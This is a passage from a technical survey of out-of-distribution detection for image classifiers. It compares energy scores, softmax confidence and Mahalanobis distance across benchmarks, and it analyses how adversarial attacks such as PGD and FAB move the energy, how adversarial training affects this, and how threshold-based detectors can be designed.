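Here h is the feature vector of the input, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary, individually and together, within a class. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which clean inputs vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, and an input differs from the nearest class average by 5 in the first and 2 in the second. Its squared distance is (5/10)² + (2/0.5)² = 0.25 + 16 = 16.25, almost all of it from the smaller difference. The distance can therefore reveal unusual features that hardly affect the logits.

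Part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage may come from how the test images were processed. LSUN-Crop and LSUN-Resize contain images from the same collection of scenes, cropped in the first and resized in the second. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, Mahalanobis distance accepted 91.18% of the cropped scenes but only 21.23% of the resized ones. Zhang and colleagues left the resized set out of their benchmark because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial.

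In their own tests, Mahalanobis distance no longer had an advantage over energy. With CIFAR-100 as the clean data, it had an AUROC of 58.7% on near outliers and 69.4% on far ones, while energy reached 80.9% and 79.8%. The two comparisons used different networks, and the version of the distance that Liu and colleagues tested needed tuning, sometimes with additional data.

Li and colleagues give a more general reason why the distance is unreliable. Only a few directions in the feature space help to separate a given set of outliers, and these can't be identified from clean data. For four ImageNet classifiers, they reduced the features to their main directions of variation, choosing the number of directions that worked best on those outliers. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the directions chosen for one set of outliers made other sets harder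 to detect.

### Near and far outliers at ImageNet scale

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks for each of the smaller datasets and used one pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the outlier sets in each group. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts an input's distance to the clean data as a whole, which removes much of the effect of features that all classes share.

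| Clean data | Outliers | Energy | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.2% | 90.7% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.8% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 82.5% | 83.3% | 61.9% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.9% | 90.1% | 74.7% | 88.1% |
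| ImageNet | Near | 75.9% | 76.0% | 55.4% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet | Far | 89.5% | 85.2% | 74.3% | 86.4% |

Energy and softmax confidence are within one point of each other on near outliers for all four datasets. Energy has a clear advantage only on ImageNet's far outliers, where it leads by four points. Part of the gap between near and far outliers on ImageNet arises because Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets by how well detectors did on them. They did this because ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that similarity in content was hard to judge.

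No method was best on every dataset. ASH, which sets many feature values to zero before computing a score, led the post-hoc methods on ImageNet with 78.2% on near outliers and 95.7% on far ones. But on CIFAR-10 it reached only 75.3% and 78.5%, far below plain energy.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning at this scale. Zhang and colleagues did not test training with outliers on the full ImageNet, because it is hard to find training outliers that don't overlap with its thousand classes or the test outliers. On ImageNet-200, Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on near outliers from the plain classifier's 83.3% to 84.8% but lowered it on far outliers from 90.1% to 89.0%.

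*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (Srivastava, Jain and Thigle, 2022) reports an older test of the margin loss, which reached an AUROC of only 70.35%. The researchers fine-tuned a small WideResNet, and their training outliers came from a collection of 2,000 photographs of classes that ImageNet does not include. Their clean data came from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, so the result does not show how well the method would work with a full ImageNet classifier.

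### Newer networks

The type of network can matter more than the choice between energy and softmax confidence. *TriScore* (October 2026) compares post-hoc scores on two convolutional ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). It uses the same five sets of outliers as Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the average AUROC. GEN is a form of entropy computed from the class probabilities.

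| Network | Energy | Softmax confidence | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| RegNet | 92.1% | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.7% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Swin-T | 77.3% | 81.5% | 85.0% |

Energy does better than softmax confidence on both convolutional networks and worse on both transformers. On ViT-B/16, a threshold that catches 95% of outliers would also reject 89.3% of clean images with energy, compared with 66.8% with softmax confidence. (*TriScore* and *OpenOOD v1.5* call this share of rejected clean images FPR@95, so their figures are not comparable with the FPR95 used here.)

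Zhang and colleagues found that the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T classified about 81% of ImageNet photographs correctly, five percentage points more than ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but did not detect outliers better. They suspect that most post-hoc methods suit convolutional networks because researchers developed the methods on those networks.

Variation in the mean logit may be part of the explanation, since it affects the energy but not softmax confidence or GEN. GEN works well on both transformers, so their class probabilities must contain useful information, which variation in the mean logit could be obscuring in the energy score. Variants of Adam, the usual optimizers for transformers, don't keep the mean logit nearly constant. To test whether this variation hurts detection, a builder can subtract each input's mean logit from all its logits before computing the energy and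 see whether the AUROC rises.

Pretraining on a large image collection does not make the energy score dependable either. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the score averaged an AUROC of 82.1% with DINOv2 and ImageNet, but ranged from 74.5% to 93.2% across the four sets of outliers.

Claros-Olivares (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that the best score depends on the network and on how far the outliers are from the clean data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes worked best for near outliers, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive for distant ones. He links the ranking to how tightly the features of each class cluster around their average. His method uses measurements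 of this clustering to predict a shortlist of suitable scores for a trained classifier, without using any outliers.

### Clean images that look different

A detector can also fail by rejecting images that the classifier should accept. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog may have higher energy than a sharp one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by combining the clean test images with corrupted photographs, newly collected photographs, and drawings and other renditions of the known classes. The AUROC of most methods on near outliers fell by more than ten points. For softmax confidence, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

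A small change in the clean data can make a threshold produce many more false alarms. In the bell-curve example, if the energies of clean inputs rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 12.6%. With a threshold set for 0.1%, it rises almost fivefold, to 0.48%. Held-out data should therefore cover the lighting, cameras and image quality that the system will encounter, and the builder has to set the threshold again when these change.

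Some of the extra alarms may be useful. On the enlarged test data, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, so it got almost half of these images wrong. The test still counts them all as images the detector should accept.

### Plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a study from May 2026, tested the energy score on photographs of apple leaves. Its ResNet-18 was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to sort 8,527 leaf images into four diseases and healthy leaves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each class, was 93.4%. The test outliers were about 8,000 photographs of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. The methods that train with outliers used 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O. The table gives the AUROC.

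| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score, no fine-tuning | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Outlier Exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Margin loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Without fine-tuning, the energy score did not separate cars from apple leaves. The study's results show almost no improvement over softmax confidence, and on flowers energy did slightly worse, although the text describes the improvement as meaningful. The text also gives 58% for softmax confidence on flowers, where the table has 41.5%. Both values are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they add up to almost 100%, which suggests that one of them was computed with the wrong sign.

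Fine-tuning with the margin loss made the detector useful on all three sets and lowered balanced accuracy by only about one point, to 92.3%. The margins were the original classifier's median energies on clean validation images and on validation outliers. This is a simple way to adapt the margins to a new network.

The extra class did even better. The study treats it as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers, but training with the margin loss also required them and used the same 1,600 photographs. A builder with such a collection has good reason to try both. The near-perfect results may depend on how narrow the clean data are, since almost any photograph that doesn't show an apple leaf can serve as an outlier.

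### Tabular data and language models

*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (August 2026) trained a deep Boltzmann machine, a version of the 1985 model with two layers of hidden units, only on normal records. Each record's score was its energy with every hidden unit set to its expected value. The study compared this method with eight others on two datasets and repeated each test with 20 random seeds.

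The first dataset describes 45,211 bank customers, and the 11.7% who subscribed to a product count as anomalies. Energy had an average AUROC of 71.3%. An autoencoder that scores records by how badly it reconstructs them averaged 73.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging the two rankings raised the AUROC to 74.5%. The second dataset contains 74,826 network connections, of which 10% are attacks meant to overload a server. On this dataset, energy reached 99.5% and the autoencoder 99.3%.

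These figures probably overstate how well the detectors would do on new records. The test included every record in each dataset, even the 90% of normal records used to train the Boltzmann machine and the autoencoder. Five of the other methods were trained on only 8,000 records, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The size of the Boltzmann machine was also chosen by its results on the bank data, using the same anomaly labels as the later test. The network data are the fairer test in this respect, but they leave little room for the methods' scores to differ.

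The network data show how AUROC can hide the effect of rare anomalies. Isolation Forest, which scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the rest, had an AUROC of 96.4%, only three points below the autoencoder's. But the area under its precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are real, was 70.2%, compared with 96.0% for the autoencoder. If one connection in 10,000 were an attack, instead of one in ten, a much larger share of both methods' alarms would be false.

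Work on language models sometimes uses "energy" to mean something else. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a composite measure, which it calls an energy score, to separate normal text from text with typing errors in 80% of its words. Its results don't show how well an energy computed from a language model's logits would work.

### What the failures have in common

Without fine-tuning, the energy score fails when outliers share the features the classifier uses to tell its classes apart. A leaf classifier, for instance, may react to spots, edges and colours that also appear on cars and flowers.

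How different outliers look to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to detect. In the leaf study, cars were expected to be easy to detect and flowers hard, but the two were about equally hard for most methods, and textures were the easiest. On CIFAR-100, the energy score led to more house numbers being accepted as clean images than indoor and outdoor scenes, although house numbers look less like the clean photographs.

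Features can sometimes be used to detect outliers that the logits don't distinguish from clean images. In the leaf study, the distance from an image to its five nearest training images in the original classifier's feature space had an AUROC of 81% on flowers, far above either logit score. In other cases, the features don't clearly separate the outliers either. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to distinguish the features of clean images from those of outliers. It could not clearly separate the harder sets, and a detector that has never seen the outliers can hardly do better with the same features.

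A builder with a few hundred outliers can run the same check. If a linear classifier separates them from clean inputs on held-out examples, a score based on features may be enough. If not, the network probably has to learn new features, for example through fine-tuning with outliers.

### Does the score answer the right question?

Li and colleagues object that logit scores measure uncertainty about the label instead of how unfamiliar the input is. They argue that many proposed improvements, including larger networks, ensembles, scores that combine logits with features, and training with outliers, do not fix this mismatch.

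One reply is that a system usually rejects inputs to avoid wrong answers, so the classifier's uncertainty may be what matters. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which appeared before the critique, points out that standard outlier tests don't take into account the classifier that the detector monitors. Such a test penalises a detector for rejecting a blurred photo of a dog even if the classifier would have labelled it a cat.

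This defence covers only some of the failures. An outlier from outside the known classes always gets a wrong label, so confidently classifying a car is a failure whether the aim is to catch errors or unfamiliar inputs. The argument is also a reason to use softmax confidence rather than energy. Claros-Olivares found that simple scores based on class probabilities were best at spotting misclassified images, on both convolutional networks and transformers.

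Another reply is that some failures come from faulty tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a benchmark of scanned documents. A detector that measures how a network reacts when parts of it are switched off had an AUROC of only 32.6% on this benchmark, but the supposed outliers were memos, a class that the network had been trained on. After he removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, and that of Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. He also cites an earlier audit of popular outlier sets for ImageNet, which found that more than half of the images in some sets showed objects from the known classes.

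But faulty tests cannot explain most of the evidence against these scores. Balachandran developed a check for known classes among the supposed outliers and applied it to 24 standard pairs of clean data and outliers. It flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and he attributes that result to the pair's difficulty.

His corrected tests support part of the critique. In 19 settings without the error, a classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them from clean inputs with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. Detectors fitted only to clean data did worse with the same measurements. The measurements contained information that distinguishes outliers, but clean data alone did not show which part of it to use.

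## Which way small adversarial changes move the energy

In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) report that PGD attacks lower an image's energy, even though they add a pattern that no camera would produce. This contradicts what they describe as the common assumption that adversarial examples leave the region of clean data. Kalita and Singh's tests support this finding. Other attacks raise the energy or hardly change it. The direction depends on what the attack optimises and how far it goes, and anyone building a detector has to know the direction before deciding which energies to flag.

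### How raising the loss can lower the energy

PGD perturbs an image to raise the cross-entropy loss. As in the earlier gradient argument, this loss equals E(x, y) − E(x), where E(x, y) is minus the logit of the correct class y. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) uses this form of the loss to compare attacks, following *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021). The loss grows when the correct logit falls or when E(x) falls. An attack on the classifier can therefore raise the loss by lowering E(x), which makes the image look more normal to the detector.

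The following logits are made up to illustrate two possible outcomes. The first of the three classes is the correct one.

| Image | Logits | E(x, y) | E(x) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8, 1, 0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | 0.001 |
| After a strong attack | 2, 15, 1 | −2.0 | −15.0 | 13.0 |
| Just across the decision boundary | 5, 5.1, 0 | −5.0 | −5.7 | 0.7 |

The strong attack raises the loss by 13. The correct logit falls from 8 to 2, which adds 6, and the energy falls from −8 to −15, which adds the other 7. A detector that flags high energy would score this image as more normal than the original. Softmax confidence would also be misleading, because it is above 0.999 for the wrong class. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that both scores may miss adversarial examples with confident wrong predictions.

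The classifier also misclassifies the third image, but here the attack stopped as soon as a wrong class scored higher than the correct one. No logit is large, so the energy rises to −5.7, and softmax confidence is only 0.52.

A single attack can pass through both states. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for training, that a small step of size η acts directly on the logits. The attack climbs the loss that training descends, so the change in energy has the opposite sign:

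η [p_y (1 − p_y) − Σ p_j²]

As before, p_y is the probability of the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong ones. While p_y is above one half, the bracket is positive and the energy rises. For the image just across the boundary, the bracket is 0.25 − 0.27, so the energy has begun to fall. After the strong attack, the bracket is almost −1. In this simplified picture, the energy peaks near the decision boundary and then falls as the attack continues. Crossing the boundary does not stop PGD, because the loss can keep growing.

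The decomposition alone does not determine whether the energy rises or falls. Subtracting 12 from each logit in the second row gives −10, 3 and −11, which have the same loss of 13 but an energy of −3, well above that of the clean image. Ordinary training tends to keep the mean logit nearly constant, which makes such a large shift unlikely. Measurements are needed to determine whether real attacks behave like the example.

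### PGD on ordinary classifiers

Beadini and Masi attacked ordinary classifiers with PGD, limiting the perturbation to 8/255. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attacked images had lower energy than the clean ones after 40 steps, with almost no overlap. When they varied the number of steps from 0 to 40, accuracy fell from 84% to 8% at the smallest nonzero number of steps they plotted and to zero at the next. The average energy kept falling as they added steps, as we would expect from the example when an attack continues after the label is already wrong.

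They then built a detector that flags an input if its energy is at or below a threshold, and pointed out that this reverses the rule for natural outliers.

| Clean data | Attack and limit | Attacked images caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | 98.38% | 1.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | APGD, 8/255 | 85.45% | 1.19% |
| Imagenette | PGD, 8/255 | 98.24% | 1.37% |
| Imagenette | PGD, 16/255 | 99.6% | 0.00% |

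APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and is generally more reliable. The detector missed about one in seven APGD images, compared with one in 62 for PGD. For comparison, Beadini and Masi quote another paper's results for two older detectors on PGD examples from CIFAR-10. One combines the density of features with an estimate of uncertainty and caught 92.27%, while the other measures the local dimension of the features and caught 94.39%, with similar false-alarm rates.

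Beadini and Masi chose the threshold that maximised the geometric mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of clean images accepted. Computing that mean requires examples of the attack. A builder who doesn't know what attack to expect would have to set the threshold from clean energies alone, and the detection rate could then differ from these figures.

The size of the drop also depends on the network. Mirza and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20, 32 and 56 layers and found that the attack lowered the energy much less in the deeper ones. On CIFAR-100 the difference between depths was smaller, and the energies of all three networks fell to around −50. So a lower energy threshold set for one network won't work for another, and neither will an upper one.

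### Attacks with other aims

Mirza and colleagues also compared attacks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier, a WideResNet with 94.78% accuracy on clean images. Most attacks limited changes to 8/255 and ran for 20 steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which measures changes by their Euclidean length, ran for 200 steps, and the Square attack was allowed 1,000 queries to the classifier.

| Attack | What it looks for | Energy compared with clean images |
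|---|---|---|
| PGD | A high cross-entropy loss | Much lower, almost no overlap |
| PGD-KL | A prediction far from the original one | Much lower |
| APGD | A high cross-entropy loss | Lower, except for a small fraction |
| Targeted APGD | A particular wrong class | Higher |
| FAB | The smallest change that crosses the boundary | Higher |
| Square | Any wrong class, by random changes without gradients | Largely overlapping |
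| Carlini-Wagner | A small change that makes a wrong logit the largest | Almost completely overlapping |

A small fraction of APGD images have normal energies, which is consistent with the lower detection rate that Beadini and Masi measured for this attack. FAB matches the third row of the example because it stops close to the decision boundary and raises the energy. The Carlini-Wagner attack also makes only a small change, but the energies of its images largely overlap with those of clean images, so an image near the boundary need not stand out as much as the example suggests.

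PGD-KL lowered the energy about as much as PGD, although the classifier still labelled about a third of the images correctly. Mirza and colleagues found that for some images, the attack had raised the logit of the correct class. Making a correct prediction more confident is one way to change it from the original prediction. Low energy can therefore be a sign of tampering even when the classifier is right, and a test that counts only successful attacks would miss these images.

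For targeted attacks, Mirza and colleagues explain the higher energy by the same decomposition. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for a wrong label t, which is E(x, t) − E(x), and raising E(x) helps lower it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with only two classes, making the correct class less likely is the same as making the wrong class more likely. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so its targeted and untargeted versions would take identical steps and reach the same energy, even though the decomposition predicts that they move the energy in opposite directions.

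The loss function probably matters more than the target. Mirza and colleagues took most of their attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection, whose targeted APGD normally uses a ratio of differences between logits instead of cross-entropy. This ratio stays the same if all the logits double. Once the wrong class has the largest logit, scaling up the logits does not improve the loss, so optimizing it does little to push the energy down. An untargeted APGD with a loss of this kind also did not clearly lower the energy. The main text groups it with the attacks that distort the logits less, while the supplement lists it among those that raise the energy.

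Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, extended the comparison to ImageNet and to more attacks, including FGSM and a version of PGD that uses a diffusion model. They again found that different attacks shift the energy differently.

### Energy scores against four attacks

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc scores on images from four attacks, all aimed only at the classifier. PGD and FGSM limited changes to 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the nearest decision boundary. Masked PGD changes only a small patch of the image, with no limit on how much its pixels change, so the patch is visible.

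The table gives the AUROC of the energy score, with high energy counting as abnormal. The classifier is a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. (The paper also lists a Swin-T transformer and the smaller ImageNet-200, but their figures are identical, probably because of a copying error.)

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 39.61% | 24.49% | 0.12% |
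| Masked PGD | 73.80% | 66.61% | 10.64% |
| FGSM | 81.04% | 88.14% | 74.42% |
| DeepFool | 84.71% | 65.44% | 63.79% |

The difference between attacks matches the illustration. DeepFool stops near the boundary, and its images mostly have higher energies than clean ones. FGSM takes one large step, so it can't keep increasing the wrong logit the way PGD does. On CIFAR-10, FGSM fooled the classifier on only 59.21% of images, compared with 99.88% for PGD, so many of the FGSM images may have been on the correct side of the boundary. Someone who tests only with FGSM would conclude that a detector that flags high energy works against adversarial examples. Lorenz and colleagues advise against using FGSM because it is weaker than PGD.

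On ImageNet, a PGD-attacked image had a higher energy than a clean one in only about one pair in 800, so a detector that flagged low energy would have an AUROC of 99.88%. On CIFAR-10, such a detector would reach only about 60%, far below the near-perfect detection that Beadini and Masi report at the same limit. The two studies used different networks, and their PGD settings may also differ. The FPR95 of 99.58% means that very few of the PGD examples had unusually high energies, so most must have energies below those of the clean images or among them.

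Against PGD, the largest logit had almost the same AUROC as the energy, with 39.65% on CIFAR-10 and 0.12% on ImageNet, and softmax confidence was only a few points better. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the features, reached 99.95% on ImageNet, so the attacked features must have been far from those of clean images even though the logits looked more normal than clean ones. But against DeepFool on the same network, the distance scored 49.18%, no better than guessing.

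Relative Mahalanobis distance gave the most consistent results. Its AUROC was between 74% and 86% for every attack on the two CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet it ranged from 50.99% for masked PGD to 95.23% for PGD. Lorenz and colleagues judge that all 16 scores perform inadequately.

### A model trained on energies

The tests so far used ordinary classifiers. A model trained to give its own samples high energy might resist the reversal. In his master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) tested one such model on CIFAR-10, using its energy as the detection score. The model learns both to classify images and to estimate their density.

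The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 50%, and a completely reversed ranking scores about 31%. FGM, the fast gradient method, takes a single step, like FGSM.

| Attack | How it measures size | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | Largest change | 95.37% | 99.97% | 100.00% |
| PGD | Largest change | 33.82% | 34.64% | 34.59% |
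| FGM | Euclidean length | 64.29% | 69.33% | 70.31% |
| PGD | Euclidean length | 65.30% | 70.76% | 51.61% |

When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, the detector caught nearly every FGM image, but PGD raised the estimated density so much that it almost completely reversed the detector's ranking of clean and adversarial images. Training on energies therefore did not remove the low-energy regions that PGD can reach. The limits were far larger than the usual 8/255 (about 0.03), so this result is weak evidence about subtle attacks.

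With the more ordinary limits on Euclidean length, detection of PGD first improved as the limit grew, then fell back almost to chance. This would fit an energy that rises near the decision boundary and falls beyond it, but three values from one model are weak evidence for such a curve.

### The case for high energy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, argue that adversarial changes almost surely move images from the dense regions of clean data into low-density regions, where energy is high. They base a training method on this view. Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10 classifiers and PGD with 20 steps, so it seems at first to contradict the results above.

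Much of the disagreement arises because some papers plot E(x, y) rather than E(x). If y is the correct label, E(x, y) is minus the correct logit, so any attack that lowers this logit raises E(x, y). In the example, the strong attack raises E(x, y) from −8 to −2 while E(x) drops from −8 to −15. Mirza and colleagues measured both energies on their WideResNet and also found that E(x, y) rose and E(x) fell as the number of PGD steps grew.

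The correct label isn't available to a detector. The detector could use the classifier's predicted label instead, but E(x, y) for that label is minus the largest logit, which is close to E(x). After the strong attack, E(x, y) for the predicted label would be −15. High values of E(x, y) for the correct label therefore don't support a detector that flags high energy.

The models differ too. Jiang and colleagues illustrate the high-energy claim with JEM and a later version of it, SADAJEM, rather than with ordinary classifiers. They also report the average difference in energy between each clean image and its attacked copy:

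| Training | Average energy difference | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |

These differences are unsigned, so they show how far an attack moves the energy but not in which direction. They are smaller for the more robust classifiers.

### What adversarial training does to the gap

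Adversarial training teaches a classifier to correctly label adversarial examples created during training. TRADES, a version of this method, also keeps the predictions for clean and attacked images close together. In the plots by Jiang and colleagues, the energies of clean and attacked images almost completely overlap after adversarial training.

Mirza and colleagues found the same for E(x). They used published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and subtracted the energy of each attacked test image from that of the clean original. The classifiers' accuracy under attack ranged from 49.25% to 70.69%. The higher it was, the closer the differences were to zero and the less they varied. Training had not explicitly aimed for this. A likely reason is that a network that must give both images the same label has to give them similar logits, and similar logits have similar energies.

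The energy score therefore stops distinguishing PGD-attacked images from clean ones when the classifier becomes robust. This matters less because fewer attacks succeed against such a classifier. But even the best classifier in this comparison got almost 30% of attacked images wrong, and a threshold on the energy would do little to find them.

The gap between clean and attacked energies can also return during training. Mirza and colleagues found that the two stayed close for the first two of three phases of standard adversarial training. In the third phase, the classifier began to overfit. Its errors on attacked test images increased, and the energies of attacked training images rose above those of the originals.

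A classifier trained with one-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks. According to Mirza and colleagues' 2025 paper, the energy gap then reverses, and attacked images have lower energy than the originals. The training method alone is not enough to predict the direction, so a builder who uses an adversarially trained classifier should measure it on the final network.

### One threshold or two

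A single upper threshold on energy is the right choice if the detector only has to catch natural outliers. PGD examples on an ordinary classifier mostly have low energy, so this detector accepts them. A single lower threshold, like the one Beadini and Masi used, catches them but accepts the outliers. A system that may receive both needs two thresholds and should reject any input whose energy lies outside them. Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test also rejects values that are too high or too low, but it applies to batches of inputs.

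Both thresholds can be set from clean data, but they share the total false-alarm rate. With 2,000 held-out clean inputs and a total rate of 5%, an equal split leaves 50 energies below the lower threshold and 50 above the upper one. The upper threshold must then be higher than if it were used alone, so the detector misses more outliers. Suppose again that the energies of clean inputs and outliers follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that catches 67% of outliers when all the false alarms are at the upper end would catch 55% when only half are. One that catches 97% would drop to 94%.

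The two thresholds don't have to flag equal shares of clean inputs. If PGD pushes energies far below those of clean images, as it did on Imagenette, the lower threshold can be set so that only 0.5% of clean inputs fall below it. With another 4.5% above the upper threshold, the weaker detector in this example would still catch 65% of outliers. But only ten of the 2,000 clean energies would then determine the lower threshold, so the builder should collect more clean data before relying on it.

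False alarms at the low and high ends of the energy range affect different kinds of input. Mirza and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by their energy in an adversarially trained classifier. The classifier got none of the 6,500 lowest-energy images wrong, but it got 2,724 of the 9,224 highest-energy images wrong, or about 30%. A false alarm at the high end therefore often prevents a misclassification, while one at the low end usually rejects an image that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

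Fine-tuning with the margin loss may spread clean energies downwards into the range where PGD examples would otherwise stand out. The builder has to set both thresholds again after fine-tuning and repeat the attack tests.

The score used for AUROC also needs adjusting, because AUROC treats abnormality as increasing in one direction. A simple replacement is the energy's distance from the median clean energy. If the median is −8, the image after the strong attack scores 7 and the one just across the boundary scores 2.3, so both count as more abnormal than a typical clean image. If clean energies spread further on one side of the median than on the other, a fairer measure is the share of clean energies that are more extreme than the image's on the same side.

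A detector with two thresholds still misses any attack that leaves the energy in the normal range. The Carlini-Wagner and Square attacks often did this although they weren't designed to, and Beadini and Masi designed a version of PGD that does. Before choosing the thresholds, a builder should plot the energies of clean images next to those from PGD, a minimal-change attack such as DeepFool, and an attack that doesn't use cross-entropy. If the energies from the last two attacks overlap with the clean ones, moving the thresholds can't separate them, and the detector needs a second score, such as one based on features.

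## Training the energy on adversarial examples

When attacked images have normal energies, no threshold can separate them from clean ones, but retraining the network can change the energies in two opposite ways. It can raise the energy of adversarial examples so that a threshold can flag them, or it can make the energy low and flat around clean images so that a small perturbation has little effect and the classifier still gives the right answer.

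A single energy function can't both stay nearly flat around an image and assign clearly different energies to adversarial copies of it. An adversarial example differs from its clean original by at most ε in any colour value. If the energy changes by at most L per unit of that difference, the attack can change it by at most Lε. At the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, a gap of 2 between clean and attacked energies requires a slope L of at least 64. If training reduces the slope to 5, the gap is at most 0.16, which would be lost in the normal variation among clean images.

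A third approach uses the energy to repair the input. Before classifying an image, the system alters it to lower its energy, which is meant to remove the perturbation.

### Layer-wise energy separation

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, trained a small separate network to flag adversarial examples. It has three convolutional layers and about 5,900 parameters, and it needs no access to the classifier it protects. The energy of a layer is the average absolute value of its outputs, so outputs of 0.3, −0.5, 0.1 and 0 give an energy of 0.225. This energy has no connection to logits or to a probability density. The loss for each layer is

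loss = mean of (E(x_clean) − λ_n)² + mean of (E(x_adv) − λ_a)²

The target for clean images, λ_n, is 0.1 in every layer. The target for adversarial examples, λ_a, is 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Unlike the margin loss, this loss also penalises energies that overshoot their target. Training goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the source model, on clean data and attack it with PGD at a limit of 8/255.
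2. Train the first layer of the detector on clean and attacked images for 500 epochs.
3. Freeze that layer and train the second, then freeze both and train the third.
4. Compute the third layer's energy for 200 clean images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile.

The whole process took one to two hours on a GPU. The loss is a squared error with two targets, so its ideal solution has the same form as that of the margin loss. The ideal energy is pλ_n + (1 − p)λ_a, where p is the probability that an image is clean. The detector is therefore a binary classifier that separates clean images from PGD examples.

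The main test used CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 as the source model and a VGG19 as the protected classifier. The attacks in the table target the VGG19 directly but are not designed to evade the detector. The last two columns give the share of attacked images that the classifier misclassifies and the system accepts.

| Test attack | AUROC | Errors accepted, no detector | Errors accepted, with detector |
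|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 98% | 77% | 0% |
| APGD | 78% | 92% | 39% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 79% | 100% | 39% |
| Square | 80% | 99% | 39% |
| FAB | 50% | 99% | 92% |

These AUROC figures change with the threshold in the paper's other experiments, but a true AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. They seem to be the average of the share of attacked images caught and the share of clean images accepted. If the detector accepts 95% of clean images and catches every attack, that average is 97.5%, which matches the best scores. At that acceptance rate, a score of 79% would mean that it catches about 63% of attacked images, and a score of 50% would mean that it catches 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

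The test attacks that the detector reliably catches resemble the training attack. FGSM and PGD both follow the signs of the gradient, which leaves a noise-like pattern across the image. The detector also catches random noise, so it probably reacts to this kind of texture rather than to anything specific to an attack. If so, it might also flag a photograph with a lot of harmless sensor noise. However, the detector misses more than a third of the images perturbed by APGD, the attack most closely related to PGD. Moitra and colleagues attribute the detector's failure on FAB to the attack's minimal perturbations, which hardly change the energy.

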